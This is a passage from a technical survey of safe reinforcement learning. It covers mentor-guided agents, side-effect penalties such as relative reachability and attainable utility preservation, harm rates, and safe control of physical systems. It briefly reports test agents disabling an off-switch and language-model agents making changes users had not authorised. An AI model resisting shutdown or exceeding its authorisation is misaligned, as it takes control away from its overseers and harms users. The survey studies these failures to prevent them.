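The agent makes a mistake in the last row, but the mentor chose the same action only 4 degrees away, so the mistake adds at most 0.04 to the risk of catastrophe. In general, no single mistake adds more than $L\varepsilon$. The agent needs to know how far the current state is from the nearest relevant one on record, but it doesn't need to know $L$.

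### Why the total risk has to shrink

An agent can have a vanishing average regret and still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Its probability of avoiding one for the whole run is the product of its probabilities at each step:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu(s_t,a_t)$$

Suppose the risk of failure at each step of a $T$-step run is $1/\sqrt T$, which is 0.001 when $T$ is a million. The risk per step tends to zero as runs get longer, but the agent's chance of getting through the million steps is about $e^{-1000}$. If the risk per step is $1/T$, the risks over the run always add up to 1, and the chance is about 37% however long the run. The agent becomes reliable only if this total tends to zero. If the risk per step is $1/T^{3/2}$, for example, the total over a million steps is 0.001 and the chance of success is 99.9%.

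Although each step adds to the total, the total can be smaller for a longer planned run because the designer sets $\varepsilon$ according to the run's length. For one-dimensional states scaled to lie between 0 and 1, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 for 10,000 steps and 0.001 for a million. The agent in the longer run is stricter about which states count as familiar, and asks the mentor more questions.

Even with local generalisation, a few questions may not be enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that if the mentor's policy can be anything, every agent whose number of questions grows more slowly than $T$ is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Their proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into many sections and chooses the safe action in each one independently, so advice about one section doesn't help in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, $L$ is 1 and the agent asks 1,000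 questions in a million steps. The agent never asks about at least nine in ten of the sections, and has to guess there. Each wrong action adds only 0.000025 to the risk on average, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.001%, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

The mentor's policy therefore has to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. A standard measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of states for which the class contains every possible combination of actions. The class of policies that run fast below some temperature and slow above it has a VC dimension of 1, because none of them runs slow in the colder of two states and fast in the hotter one.

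An environment could still keep producing temperatures close to the mentor's switching point, where the agent is most likely to be wrong. The theorem therefore also requires either that the next state is random enough not to concentrate in a small region, or that the policy class has finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition. The class of these temperature policies fails the stricter condition if temperature varies continuously.

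### From safe steps to high reward

Plaut, Zhu and Russell studied only how to avoid catastrophe, and left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward in an MDP with traps and no resets. Plaut and colleagues showed that it can in a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They proved this with three reductions, each turning a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

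1. *From constant feedback to occasional questions.* Take a standard algorithm that learns to predict the mentor's action when someone reveals the right answer after every step. For a class with VC dimension $d$, it makes about $d\log T$ mistakes. Now ask at random, $k$ times in $T$ steps on average, and let the algorithm learn only from those answers. The number of mistakes grows by a factor of about $T/k$.
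2. *From few mistakes to little risk.* Add the rule for unfamiliar states. Each mistake then adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk, so the total is at most $L\varepsilon$ times the number of mistakes.
3. *From little risk to high reward.* A wrong step in an MDP can reduce the reward at every later step, by up to $T$ in all. Regret is therefore at most about $T$ times the total risk. The algorithm itself does not change.

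They set $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(n+1)}$ and $k=T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Leaving out logarithms and other constants, this gives:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)\;\lesssim\;T\cdot L\,T^{-\frac{1}{n+1}}\cdot T^{\frac{1}{2n+2}}\;=\;L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

The number of questions is of the same order. For a million steps, with $L$ equal to 1 and every constant and logarithm left out, the quantities are:

| | $n=1$ | $n=3$ | $n=10$ |
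|---|---|---|---|
| Distance $\varepsilon$ within which a state is familiar | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.28 |
| Random questions | 31,600 | 178,000 | 534,000 |
| Questions in unfamiliar states | 1,000 | 31,600 | 285,000 |
| Mistakes | 32 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| Total added risk | 0.032 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Regret | 31,600 | 178,000 | 534,000 |

The third reduction depends on a way of splitting regret. Let $s^m_t$ be the mentor's state at step $t$ and $s_t$ the agent's, when each follows its own path from the same start. Adding and subtracting what the mentor would earn in the agent's states gives:

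$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r(s^m_t,\pi^m(s^m_t))-r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))\big)}_{\text{regret due to states}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))-r(s_t,a_t)\big)}_{\text{regret due to actions}}$$

Suppose the mentor always runs the machine fast and the agent takes "overdrive" at the first step. Both actions earn 1 at that step, and every action earns 0 once the machine is broken, so the regret due to actions is zero. The regret due to states is about 667,000 after a million steps. Measures that don't count the lasting effects of past mistakes leave out the regret due to states.

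Plaut and colleagues bound this loss by showing that the agent and the mentor are likely to be in similar situations throughout. At any step, the probability that the agent is in a given set of states is lower than the mentor's by at most the total added risk so far. Each step can lose at most 1 unit of reward, so $T$ steps lose at most $T$ times the total risk. This bound is useless if the total risk grows even slowly with $T$, so the second reduction has to make it shrink to zero.

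The argument relies on a stronger form of local generalisation, in which borrowed advice must barely change the probabilities of the next state. This is demanding when states can be arbitrarily close together, because wherever the mentor switches from fast to slow, the two speeds must have almost the same effect on what happens next, even if both are safe. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the states would place situations that call for different treatment far apart. In their example, 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray are usually similar, but would not be if the risk of cancer rose abruptly above 3 mm.

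### What the mentor and the designer have to supply

Regret here is measured against the mentor, so the guarantee is weak if the mentor is poor. If the mentor always runs the machine slow, an agent that earns 0.4 per step has no regret. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the machine at each step, it will probably break the machine within a million steps, and so will an agent that matches it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to build a high-stakes application if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for it. Kosoy's agent can learn to do much better than its advisor, but it needs an advisor that never enters a trap.

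The mentor also has to be available while the agent runs. In a run of a million steps in ten dimensions, the agent asks for help on about half of the steps, so it would hardly save a person any work. For the rate of random questions to fall to 1%, the run would have to last $10^8$ steps in one dimension and $10^{44}$ in ten. These runs are so long because the agent starts with no data and has to cover the whole state space with questions, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions $n$. Plaut and colleagues expect that data recorded before deployment would help considerably.

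A person may also take too long to answer. Plaut proposes in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that the agent do nothing or follow a fallback policy while it waits for help. This works for a machine that can safely stand idle but not for a fast-moving car, unless someone has already worked out how the car can stop safely.

Computation is another obstacle, because the algorithm keeps a weight for every policy in a finite set that approximates the whole class. For a VC dimension of 3 and a million steps, the standard bound on the size of this set is about $7\times10^{22}$ policies. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

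A mentor replaces one kind of prior knowledge with another. The agent no longer has to know which actions are dangerous, but the designer must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and have a reliable way to tell when two states are similar. Detecting unfamiliar states reliably is an open problem in machine learning, and the proof assumes that the agent does it perfectly.

Liaw and Plaut studied a simpler problem without a mentor. At each step, the agent either follows a policy it learned in training or abstains for a reward of 0. The reward for following the policy is positive in familiar states, changes gradually as states become less familiar, and may eventually become very negative. The agent tries the policy only within a certain distance of the familiar states, and its regret grows more slowly than $T$. But each state is drawn independently of the agent's earlier actions,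 so no action can lead into a trap.

### Experiments with agents that ask for help

In experiments, help can mean repairing a mistake instead of preventing one. The agents in *When to Ask for Help* (2022) learn to recognise irreversible states, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object out of its reach, and then request an intervention. On simulated control tasks, they learned from less data and with fewer interventions than the comparison methods. This approach is useful when a person can put the object back, because the state is then irreversible only for the robot. The method assumes that the best policy never needs an irreversible move.

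Plaut and several co-authors tested whether agents can recognise unfamiliar situations in CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right wall, still avoiding every obstacle. They then let the agent hand over control to a mentor for the rest of the level.

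Two simple rules worked best: asking when the agent's most probable action had a low probability, and asking at random at each step, which made help more likely the longer the agent took. More sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar states did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level. Asking at random at each step works only because running to the wall is harmless in CoinRun. If the wall were deadly, help would often come too late. The experiment also used episodes, so it tested how well unfamiliar states could be detected but not whether the agent could learn in one unbroken run.

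A simple instruction can make language-model agents more cautious. In another experiment that Plaut describes, researchers gave 12 models 144 tasks involving simulated tools and told them they could quit. A separate language model rated safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. When the instructions listed the situations in which the agent had to quit, such as when it could not rule out harm, the average safety score rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Only mentioning the option raised safety by 0.17. The experiment did not show whether quitting itself made the agents safer or whether any reminder about safety would have had the same effect. Quitting is also safe only if stopping halfway through a task does no harm.

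## What about harms that no constraint names?

A cost limit protects only what its designer listed. Suppose the agent that runs the machine also fetches parts from a shelf, and someone has left a vase on the shortest route. The designer put a cost on overheating but did not anticipate the vase. An agent that walks into the vase arrives sooner, stays within its cost limit and has low regret, so every guarantee about cost still holds.

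Current agents make mistakes of this kind. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of 11 frontier language models on 201 office tasks. In 15.2% of runs, the models made changes the user had not authorised. Among runs that achieved the goal, the rate was 12.8%. Ambiguous instructions raised the risk, but the rate averaged 8.4% on traps without ambiguity.

If an agent would break a vase to save a few seconds, the designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the agent could still break other things the designer didn't list. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes a general penalty for changing the environment. The penalty should be large enough to outweigh the few seconds saved by breaking a vase, but small enough that an agent asked for an omelette still breaks the eggs.

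### Measuring change against a baseline

At each step, the agent receives its task reward minus a penalty:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. In conservative exploration, the baseline was a level of reward to keep up with. Side-effect penalties instead use it as a reference point for measuring impact, a difference that *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. There are three common choices:

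- *Starting state*: the state in which the agent began.
- *Inaction*: the state that the environment would be in now if the agent had never acted.
- *Stepwise inaction*: the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at the last step only.

The simplest measure of deviation is whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, as in the return rule of Moldovan and Abbeel. But this gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead counts how many states the agent can no longer reach. Let $R(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$:

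$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\big(\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big),\qquad d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';y)-R(s;y),\,0\big)$$

$N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. If the discount $\gamma_r$ is 1, $R$ is the highest probability of ever reaching $y$ from $x$. An agent with a Cool machine can then reach Cool, Hot and Broken. Running fast leaves all three reachable, so it has no penalty. "Overdrive" makes two of the three unreachable, so its penalty is 2/3, even though nobody has assigned a cost to breaking the machine.

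The formula can also penalize later damage less than earlier damage. Suppose a room contains ten vases, which the agent can break but not repair, and each state records which ones are intact. Breaking the first vase makes half of the states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. The second vase adds 0.25, and the tenth adds only about 0.001, so an agent that has already done a lot of damage has little reason to stop.

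### Incentives that a bad baseline creates

Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices on small grids. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who will eat it, and the agent only has to reach a goal. In another, the belt carries a vase that will fall off and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt. In the third, a box blocks the way, and taking the shortest route pushes it permanently into a corner. The table shows how agents behaved with discounted relative reachability.

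| Baseline | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi off the belt | Saves the vase | Avoids the corner |
| Inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase, then puts it back on the belt | Avoids the corner |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase | Avoids the corner |

A starting-state baseline gives the agent a reason to prevent other people's changes, which is called *interference*. An inaction baseline gives it a reason to undo its own work, which is called *offsetting*. If the agent saves a vase that would otherwise have broken, the intact vase counts as a deviation at every step until the agent puts it back. On the box grid, the simpler return measure failed with every baseline. Whichever way the agent pushes the box, it ends up on the box's other side and cannot restore the starting position. It therefore receives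 the full penalty on every route and takes the shortest one.

These results are a best case, because the researchers chose $\beta$ separately for each penalty and grid, using a hidden score that included the side effect. A designer who has overlooked vases would not have that score.

The stepwise baseline has trouble with delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and from then on it will break even if the agent does nothing, so the agent is never penalised. The usual solution is to simulate the future twice, once after the agent's action and once after inaction, with the agent doing nothing from then on. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna et al., 2020) shows that this can still fail. An agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. In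 the simulation the agent never closes the door, so it is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing it.

They therefore return to the inaction baseline and rely on the task reward to discourage undesirable offsetting, for example by rewarding every state in which the vase is safe. Their agent also earns a reward for remaining able to complete future tasks, if those tasks would have been possible had it done nothing. On the box grid and a puzzle with two boxes, agents rewarded for being able to return to the start caused as many side effects as agents with no such reward, while the future-task agent caused none. A neural-network version, which can handle larger problems, averaged about one side effect per episode on a three-box puzzle, compared with three without the extra reward.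 In this experiment, they set the weight on the extra reward as high as the task allowed, which requires no hidden score.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of a car on a highway, where inaction probably causes a crash. Almost anything the agent does looks harmless compared with a crash. Agents that control something continuously therefore need someone to design a different default, such as following the road.

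### Staying able to pursue other goals

*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, replaces reachable states with a set of auxiliary goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the agent's reward as

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most discounted reward that the agent could earn for auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The agent doesn't pursue these goals. It pays a penalty for any action that changes how well it could pursue them. With one goal for each of ten vases, the top of the fraction is as large for the tenth vase as for the first.

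The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. If someone is about to switch the agent off, the agent could preserve its ability to pursue almost every goal by disabling the switch. A penalty on losses alone would permit this.

The first tests used random auxiliary goals on five small grids. The full version of AUP, which simulates delayed effects, completed the tasks without pushing a box into a corner, bumping into a person or putting a rescued vase back on the belt. It also left an off-switch alone and did not block a pallet on its way to a person. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline disabled the off-switch and put the vase back. Turner and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the baseline and the absolute value, and expect relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same choices. On the box grid, five random goals were enough. The researchers think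 this is because actions such as trapping a box affect many goals at once, probably including the one the designer forgot.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in SafeLife, a much larger environment. Its cells live and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life, so a small disturbance can spread (*SafeLife 1.0*, 2019). The agent earns reward for building or removing patterns of cells, and the side-effect score measures damage to green cells, which don't affect the reward. AUP used a single auxiliary goal, derived from a neural network trained on random exploration. The baseline was the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

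| Task | Side effects with AUP | Reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

Penalising every difference from the starting state prevented more damage than AUP in some of the static tasks, but earned less reward. When new cells kept appearing, agents with that penalty usually earned nothing. AUP is more permissive because it penalises reversible changes only lightly. If the agent can move between two states in $k$ steps in either direction, the best discounted value of any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between them by at most $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$. For ten steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the difference is at most about 9.6, out of a maximum value of 100.

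These methods do not make learning safe. In SafeLife, the agent explored at random for 100,000 steps and spent another million learning values for the auxiliary goal before the penalty took effect. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that AUP "can still make expensive mistakes during training". Krakovna and colleagues describe safe exploration as a learning problem and side effects as a reward design problem, and consider methods for either one incomplete as solutions to the other. An agent in a single continuous run might have to break a vase to learn that broken vases stay broken, unless it knew the relevant transitions in advance.

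### Penalties in a run that never ends

All these experiments used episodes, and each baseline has a further problem in an endless run.

A starting state becomes less relevant with time. Krakovna and colleagues observe that irreversible changes also happen without the agent. Once nobody can restore the starting state, the return measure by definition gives the maximum penalty at every step. This lowers every policy's gain by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best. If the machine started in its crate, for example, the penalty is 1 whether the machine is Cool, Hot or Broken. Relative reachability does better, with a penalty of 0.25 for a working machine and 0.75 for a broken one, but it still penalises the agent for changes that other people make.

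The inaction baseline requires the agent to predict a world in which it never acted. Turner and colleagues note that the actual state may drift increasingly far from this baseline. Lindner and colleagues add that in a chaotic environment even ordinary actions lead to a completely different state, so the agent either does nothing or has a penalty too weak to prevent harm. Prediction errors can also accumulate, so a model that is wrong about only one step in a thousand will almost certainly make at least one error in 10,000 steps.

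The stepwise baseline requires only short predictions, but it penalises each change only once. Krakovna and colleagues present this as an advantage because it removes the reason for offsetting. In an endless run, however, a penalty applied once contributes nothing to the long-run average, like the single disaster discussed earlier. If breaking the vase opens a shorter route to the shelf and slightly raises the reward at every later step, no finite penalty weight is large enough to protect the vase.

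The inaction baseline would protect the vase, because the penalty continues for as long as the vase is broken. But that continuing penalty gives the agent a reason to undo its own work. A designer could instead keep a running total of stepwise penalties and subtract that total from the agent's reward at every step. This would protect the vase without giving the agent a reason to undo its work, but an agent that cooks omelettes would be penalized forever for every egg it broke. The theorems for communicating MDPs would also no longer apply, as with the permanent record of a disaster described earlier.

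AUP could use the best attainable average reward for each auxiliary goal instead of discounted values. In a communicating MDP, that average is the same from every state, so the penalty would always be zero. In other MDPs, only moves that the agent cannot undo could incur a penalty, and the stepwise baseline would penalize each such move only once.

According to *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), side effect penalties suit an agent that learns its true objective only after a delay, and so must stay able to complete many plausible tasks. In an endless run, the agent could learn that objective at any step. A limit on how much ability it may lose, checked at every step like the return rule, would therefore fit this purpose better than an average.

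### Harm that a good average hides

Sometimes the designer measures the relevant outcome, but the total doesn't show harm to individuals. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives an example of four patients who each receive either surgery or medication at two points in time. Giving everyone surgery both times produces the best total outcome, 30, but half of these treatments leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Using medication the second time lowers the total to 29 and the share of harmful treatments to a quarter.

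They define the *harm rate* of an action $a$, compared with a reference action $a'$, as the probability that it gives the same person a worse outcome:

$$\mathrm{HR}(x;a,a')=\Pr\big(Y(a)<Y(a')\;\big|\;x\big)$$

Here $x$ is the patient's current state and $Y(a)$ is the outcome the patient would have after action $a$. The learning algorithm either subtracts a multiple of the harm rate from the outcome or maximises the outcome subject to a limit on harm.

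The harm rate depends on how strongly a patient's outcomes under the two treatments are correlated, which cannot be estimated from the data because nobody observes both outcomes for the same patient. Suppose surgery is better by 1 on average, and outcomes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 under either treatment. Surgery then harms 24% of patients if the two outcomes are uncorrelated, but only about 1% if their correlation is 0.9. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations.

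A test of the method used records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months. With an assumed correlation of zero, a policy that ignored harm had an estimated outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 27%. A moderate penalty reduced these to 5.32 and 12%, and the largest penalty to 5.10 and 6.5%. The treatments in the records did worse on both measures, with an outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 38%. These are estimates from recorded data with discounted outcomes, so they don't measure harm during exploration. The method also can't detect a side effect that the recorded outcome leaves out.

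### Naming costs or penalising change

The case for naming costs is strongest where people know what the agent must avoid. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent in a chemical plant that is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The agent may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. No penalty weight corrects this, but a cost on toxicity does. The bounds on violation described earlier also require a named cost. Krakovna and colleagues proved that their future-task reward creates no incentive to interfere in deterministic environments, and Turner and colleagues proved that learning with AUP converges, but neither result limits the damage the agent does while it learns.

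Even a penalty on a specific harm can make an agent less useful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents did favours for one another, some of which could damage the work of an absent team. Penalising such damage reduced it from 43.9% to 24.1% of the risky favours, but also lowered the share of all favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic feedback about which changes had caused errors helped the agents keep granting favours in safer ways.

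The argument for general penalties is that lists of constraints are incomplete. Krakovna and colleagues expect more capable systems to be better at finding the gaps. But general penalties also require value judgements, because someone has to choose the auxiliary goals or future tasks and the weight of the penalty. Lindner and colleagues warn that as a designer lowers the weight in steps, the agent may jump from doing nothing to behaving unsafely. The best policy for the machine jumped in the same way at a penalty of 0.8.

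A designer can put limits on known harms and use a general penalty for the rest. Lindner and colleagues also suggest treating a high penalty as a signal to ask the designer for feedback. The agent could then ask about the vase before breaking it, if it can already predict that the vase would break.

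## How well do these methods work in continuous and physical systems?

Algorithms for finite MDPs, such as UCRL2, narrow their error margins as they count more visits to each state. A robot arm almost never returns to exactly the same position and speed, so its counts would stay at 0 or 1 and the margins would never narrow. Any bound that contains the number of states also becomes infinite. Dividing each measurement into ranges is practical only in small problems. A simulated swimming robot discussed below has 28 numbers in its state, so using ten ranges for each would give $10^{28}$ combinations.

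In a continuous system, the agent needs a model that carries over what it learns in one state to others. A linear model has only a few unknown numbers, and every observation helps to estimate them. A Gaussian process assumes that similar states respond in similar ways. Neural networks can represent more complicated systems, and researchers often train several and treat disagreement between them as a sign of too little data. With each of these models, the agent uses a measure of uncertainty instead of counting visits to each state. The guarantees are strongest for linear models, because a few observations rule out most of the possible systems.

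### Linear systems with limits on the state

Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study systems whose state is a single number. One of their examples is the temperature of a room. Let $x_t$ be the difference from the target temperature and $u_t$ the heat that the agent adds or removes:

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+b\,u_t+w_t$$

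Here $a$ is the share of the difference that remains after one step, $b$ is the effect of the heater, and $w_t$ is a random disturbance. The agent doesn't know $a$ or $b$. It tries to minimise the average of $q x_t^2+r u_t^2$, which combines discomfort and energy use. This is the same as maximising the average reward when the reward is $-(q x_t^2+r u_t^2)$. If the agent knew $a$ and $b$ and had no safety limits, the best rule would have the form $u_t=-Kx_t$, which is called the linear quadratic regulator.

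Safety is a separate requirement, which applies at every step:

$$D_L\;\le\;a\,x_t+b\,u_t\;\le\;D_U$$

This requirement limits the expected next temperature instead of the actual one. Normally distributed disturbances can be arbitrarily large, so no controller could keep the actual temperature within a fixed range forever. Suppose the limits are 2 degrees either side of the target and the disturbances have a standard deviation of 1 degree. Whenever the expected temperature is at the upper limit, there is a 2.3% chance that the room ends up more than 4 degrees above the target. If the disturbances have a known maximum size, the requirement is equivalent to a strict limit on the actual temperature.

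The agent must know in advance a range for $a$, a range for $b$ and a safe controller to start with. Suppose the room is 3 degrees too warm and the expected difference at the next step must lie between −1 and 1. The agent knows that $a$ is between 0.8 and 1 and $b$ is between 0.9 and 1.1. A control of −2 is too weak, because the expected difference could still be 1.2. Controls between −3.09 and −2.22 are safe for every possible $a$ and $b$. If the agent later learns that $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 1, the safe range widens to between −3.7 and −1.7.

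For a run of $T$ steps, the algorithm works as follows:

1. For about $\sqrt T$ steps, follow the starting controller and add a small random push up or down.
2. Estimate $a$ and $b$ from the results.
3. If the disturbances are small compared with the limits, use the best controller for the problem without limits, and correct its choice on the rare occasions when it falls outside the safe range.
4. Otherwise, follow $-Kx_t$ until that would break a limit, and then go only as far as the limit. Update the estimates and $K$ at intervals that double in length.

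The limits can even speed up learning. While the agent follows $-Kx_t$, the next state depends on $a$ and $b$ only through $a-bK$, so the agent cannot estimate them separately. Each time a limit forces the agent to depart from this rule, it gets data that helps distinguish $a$ from $b$.

With probability approaching 1 as $T$ grows, the agent respects the limits at every step and its regret is of order $\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If constants are also ignored, the regret over a million steps is 1,000, compared with 10,000 for earlier methods. Regret is measured against the best controller of the kind in step 4, which stops at the limits.

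This system has no traps because the heater has unlimited power, so the agent can bring the expected temperature back to the target in one step from any temperature. Limited power can create a trap. If $a$ is 1.2, $b$ is 1 and the control can't exceed 1 in either direction, any difference from the target above 5 keeps growing unless a disturbance reverses it. Schiffer and Janson expect their method to extend to limited controls, but did not prove this.

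Most machines need more than one number to describe their state. In *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026) obtained regret of order $\sqrt T$ for any number of dimensions, while requiring each limit to hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ at every step. The agent plans how widely the states should vary instead of planning individual states. For example, if the disturbances follow a normal distribution and the state averages zero, a limit of 3 with $\delta=0.05$ allows a standard deviation of at most 1.82.

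The agent first uses optimistic estimates to find the best plan that fits its data. It then mixes this plan with one it knows to be safe, using as much of the optimistic plan as its pessimistic estimates allow. For example, if the optimistic plan could have a variance of 4 and the safe plan has a variance of 2, the mixture may contain 66% of the optimistic plan. The agent also moves gradually between plans, because an abrupt change could temporarily exceed the safety limit.

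The safe plan here is to apply no control, and the theorem assumes that the system is then stable and stays within its limits by some margin. A drone without control falls, so its designer would have to supply a controller that keeps it in the air and let the agent adjust that controller.

The guarantee also permits repeated harm. With $\delta=0.05$, the agent may break a limit in one of every 20 steps forever, which is 50,000 times in a million steps. A smaller $\delta$ reduces this number but increases both the constants in the regret bound and the minimum length of the run. Both linear results are theorems, and neither paper's main text reports an experiment.

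### Nonlinear systems without resets

Air resistance, friction and joints that bend make most robots nonlinear. In *NeoRL*, Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2024) proved what they describe as the first regret bound for average cost in general nonlinear systems when learning from one unbroken run. As in the room example, "cost" means the quantity to minimise, not a separate measure of harm.

NeoRL is an optimistic algorithm like UCRL2. It models the system with a Gaussian process, picks the most favourable system that fits the data, and follows the best policy for that system. UCRL2 changes its policy when a visit count has doubled, while NeoRL changes its policy after gaining about one bit of information. NeoRL also keeps each policy for a minimum time, because switching quickly between two stable controllers can make a system unstable.

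The proof assumes that no policy can make the system run out of control. Each policy $\pi$ must have an energy function $V$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big(V(x_{t+1})\mid x_t\big)\;\le\;\gamma\,V(x_t)+K$$

for some $\gamma$ below 1 and some fixed $K$. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $K$ is 1, the expected energy settles at no more than 10, however high it was at the start. Sukhija and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for engineered systems, since motors have limited power. They proved that with limited controls, one policy that meets the condition is enough for all of them to meet it.

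This assumption, together with random disturbances in every part of the state, rules out traps. Each policy then has the same long-run average reward wherever it starts, as in an ergodic MDP. The theorem does not cover a machine that stays broken forever. NeoRL also has no limit on harm, so it could try "overdrive" on such a machine for the same reason as UCRL2.

The regret bound is of order $\Gamma_T\sqrt T$, where $\Gamma_T$ measures how much there is to learn about the system. For a commonly used kernel, $\Gamma_T$ grows as $(\log T)^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the total number of state and control dimensions. A pendulum described by its angle and speed, with one control, has $d=3$. After a million steps, its bound is about 36 million, ignoring constants. This is useless if the agent can lose at most 1 per step, because its total loss can't exceed 1 million.

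In simulations, NeoRL did far better than this. Sukhija and colleagues tested it without resets on seven systems, including a pendulum, a race car, the swimming robot and a soft arm with 58 numbers in its state. NeoRL reached the best average cost on all seven within about a thousand steps. An agent that planned using only its average model failed on two of the tasks and was unstable on two others. Unlike the version in the theorem, the tested version of NeoRL mostly used neural networks instead of Gaussian processes, and planned a limited number of steps ahead.

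An eighth test did use resets. The agent had to balance a pole on a cart, and the simulator stood the pole up again whenever it fell. NeoRL needed fewer resets than the three alternatives. To apply their theory to systems that can fail, Sukhija and colleagues suggest treating a reset as a call for human help.

### Learning the dynamics while staying able to return

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) adds safety to learning without resets. The agent is given the limits on its state and controls, but has to learn how its controls change its state. In SafeMDP, described earlier, the exact result of each action is known and the agent learns which states are harmful.

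The agent starts in a known safe set, where it can stay indefinitely. It keeps all the movement models that fit its data. A plan is acceptable only if it obeys the limits and ends in the safe set under every one of these models. The agent chooses an acceptable plan that would reach an informative state under at least one model.

For example, a drone may lack an accurate model of the airflow near a wall. It plans a path that could take it close to the wall and would return it safely under every plausible model. If it gets there, it can measure the wall's effect. If it ends up somewhere else, it learns that the model behind the plan was wrong.

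The agent can make a new plan after a few steps instead of returning to the safe set each time, as long as the new plan also leads there. The allowed failure probability covers the whole run because, with high probability, the agent's set of models contains the true one at every update. This avoids a weakness of Moldovan and Abbeel's method, which allows additional risk with each new plan.

Prajapat and colleagues proved that the agent learns enough within a finite number of updates to act almost optimally, as measured by the reward over a fixed number of future steps rather than the long-run average. The agent can find only policies it can reach by gradual changes from ones already known to be safe. The proof requires a limit on the size of disturbances and a bound on the norm of the unknown function, which engineers can rarely derive. In tests on car racing and drone navigation, the agent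 quickly learned to perform well while staying safe.

Safe sets are hard to track in continuous spaces because they can have complicated shapes. Shinde and colleagues instead use a function that indicates whether a state is safe. Their agent stays safe at each moment but may be unable to complete its task. Gaussian processes also become slow as data accumulate. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) approximates them with a faster model, and its safety guarantee holds whether or not the system is reset after each step.

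### ACPO and large neural-network policies

The methods described so far learn a model of the system and use it to plan. ACPO, by Agnihotri and colleagues, instead improves a neural-network policy directly in small steps, while trying to keep the average cost below a limit. From here on, "cost" again means harm.

To improve a policy safely, the agent must predict the average cost of a new policy from data it collected under the old one. The *advantage* $A_c^\pi(s,a)$ is the extra total cost of taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and following the old policy $\pi$ afterwards. If $C^\pi$ is the average cost of a policy and $d_\pi(s)$ the share of time it spends in state $s$, then for a new policy $\pi'$:

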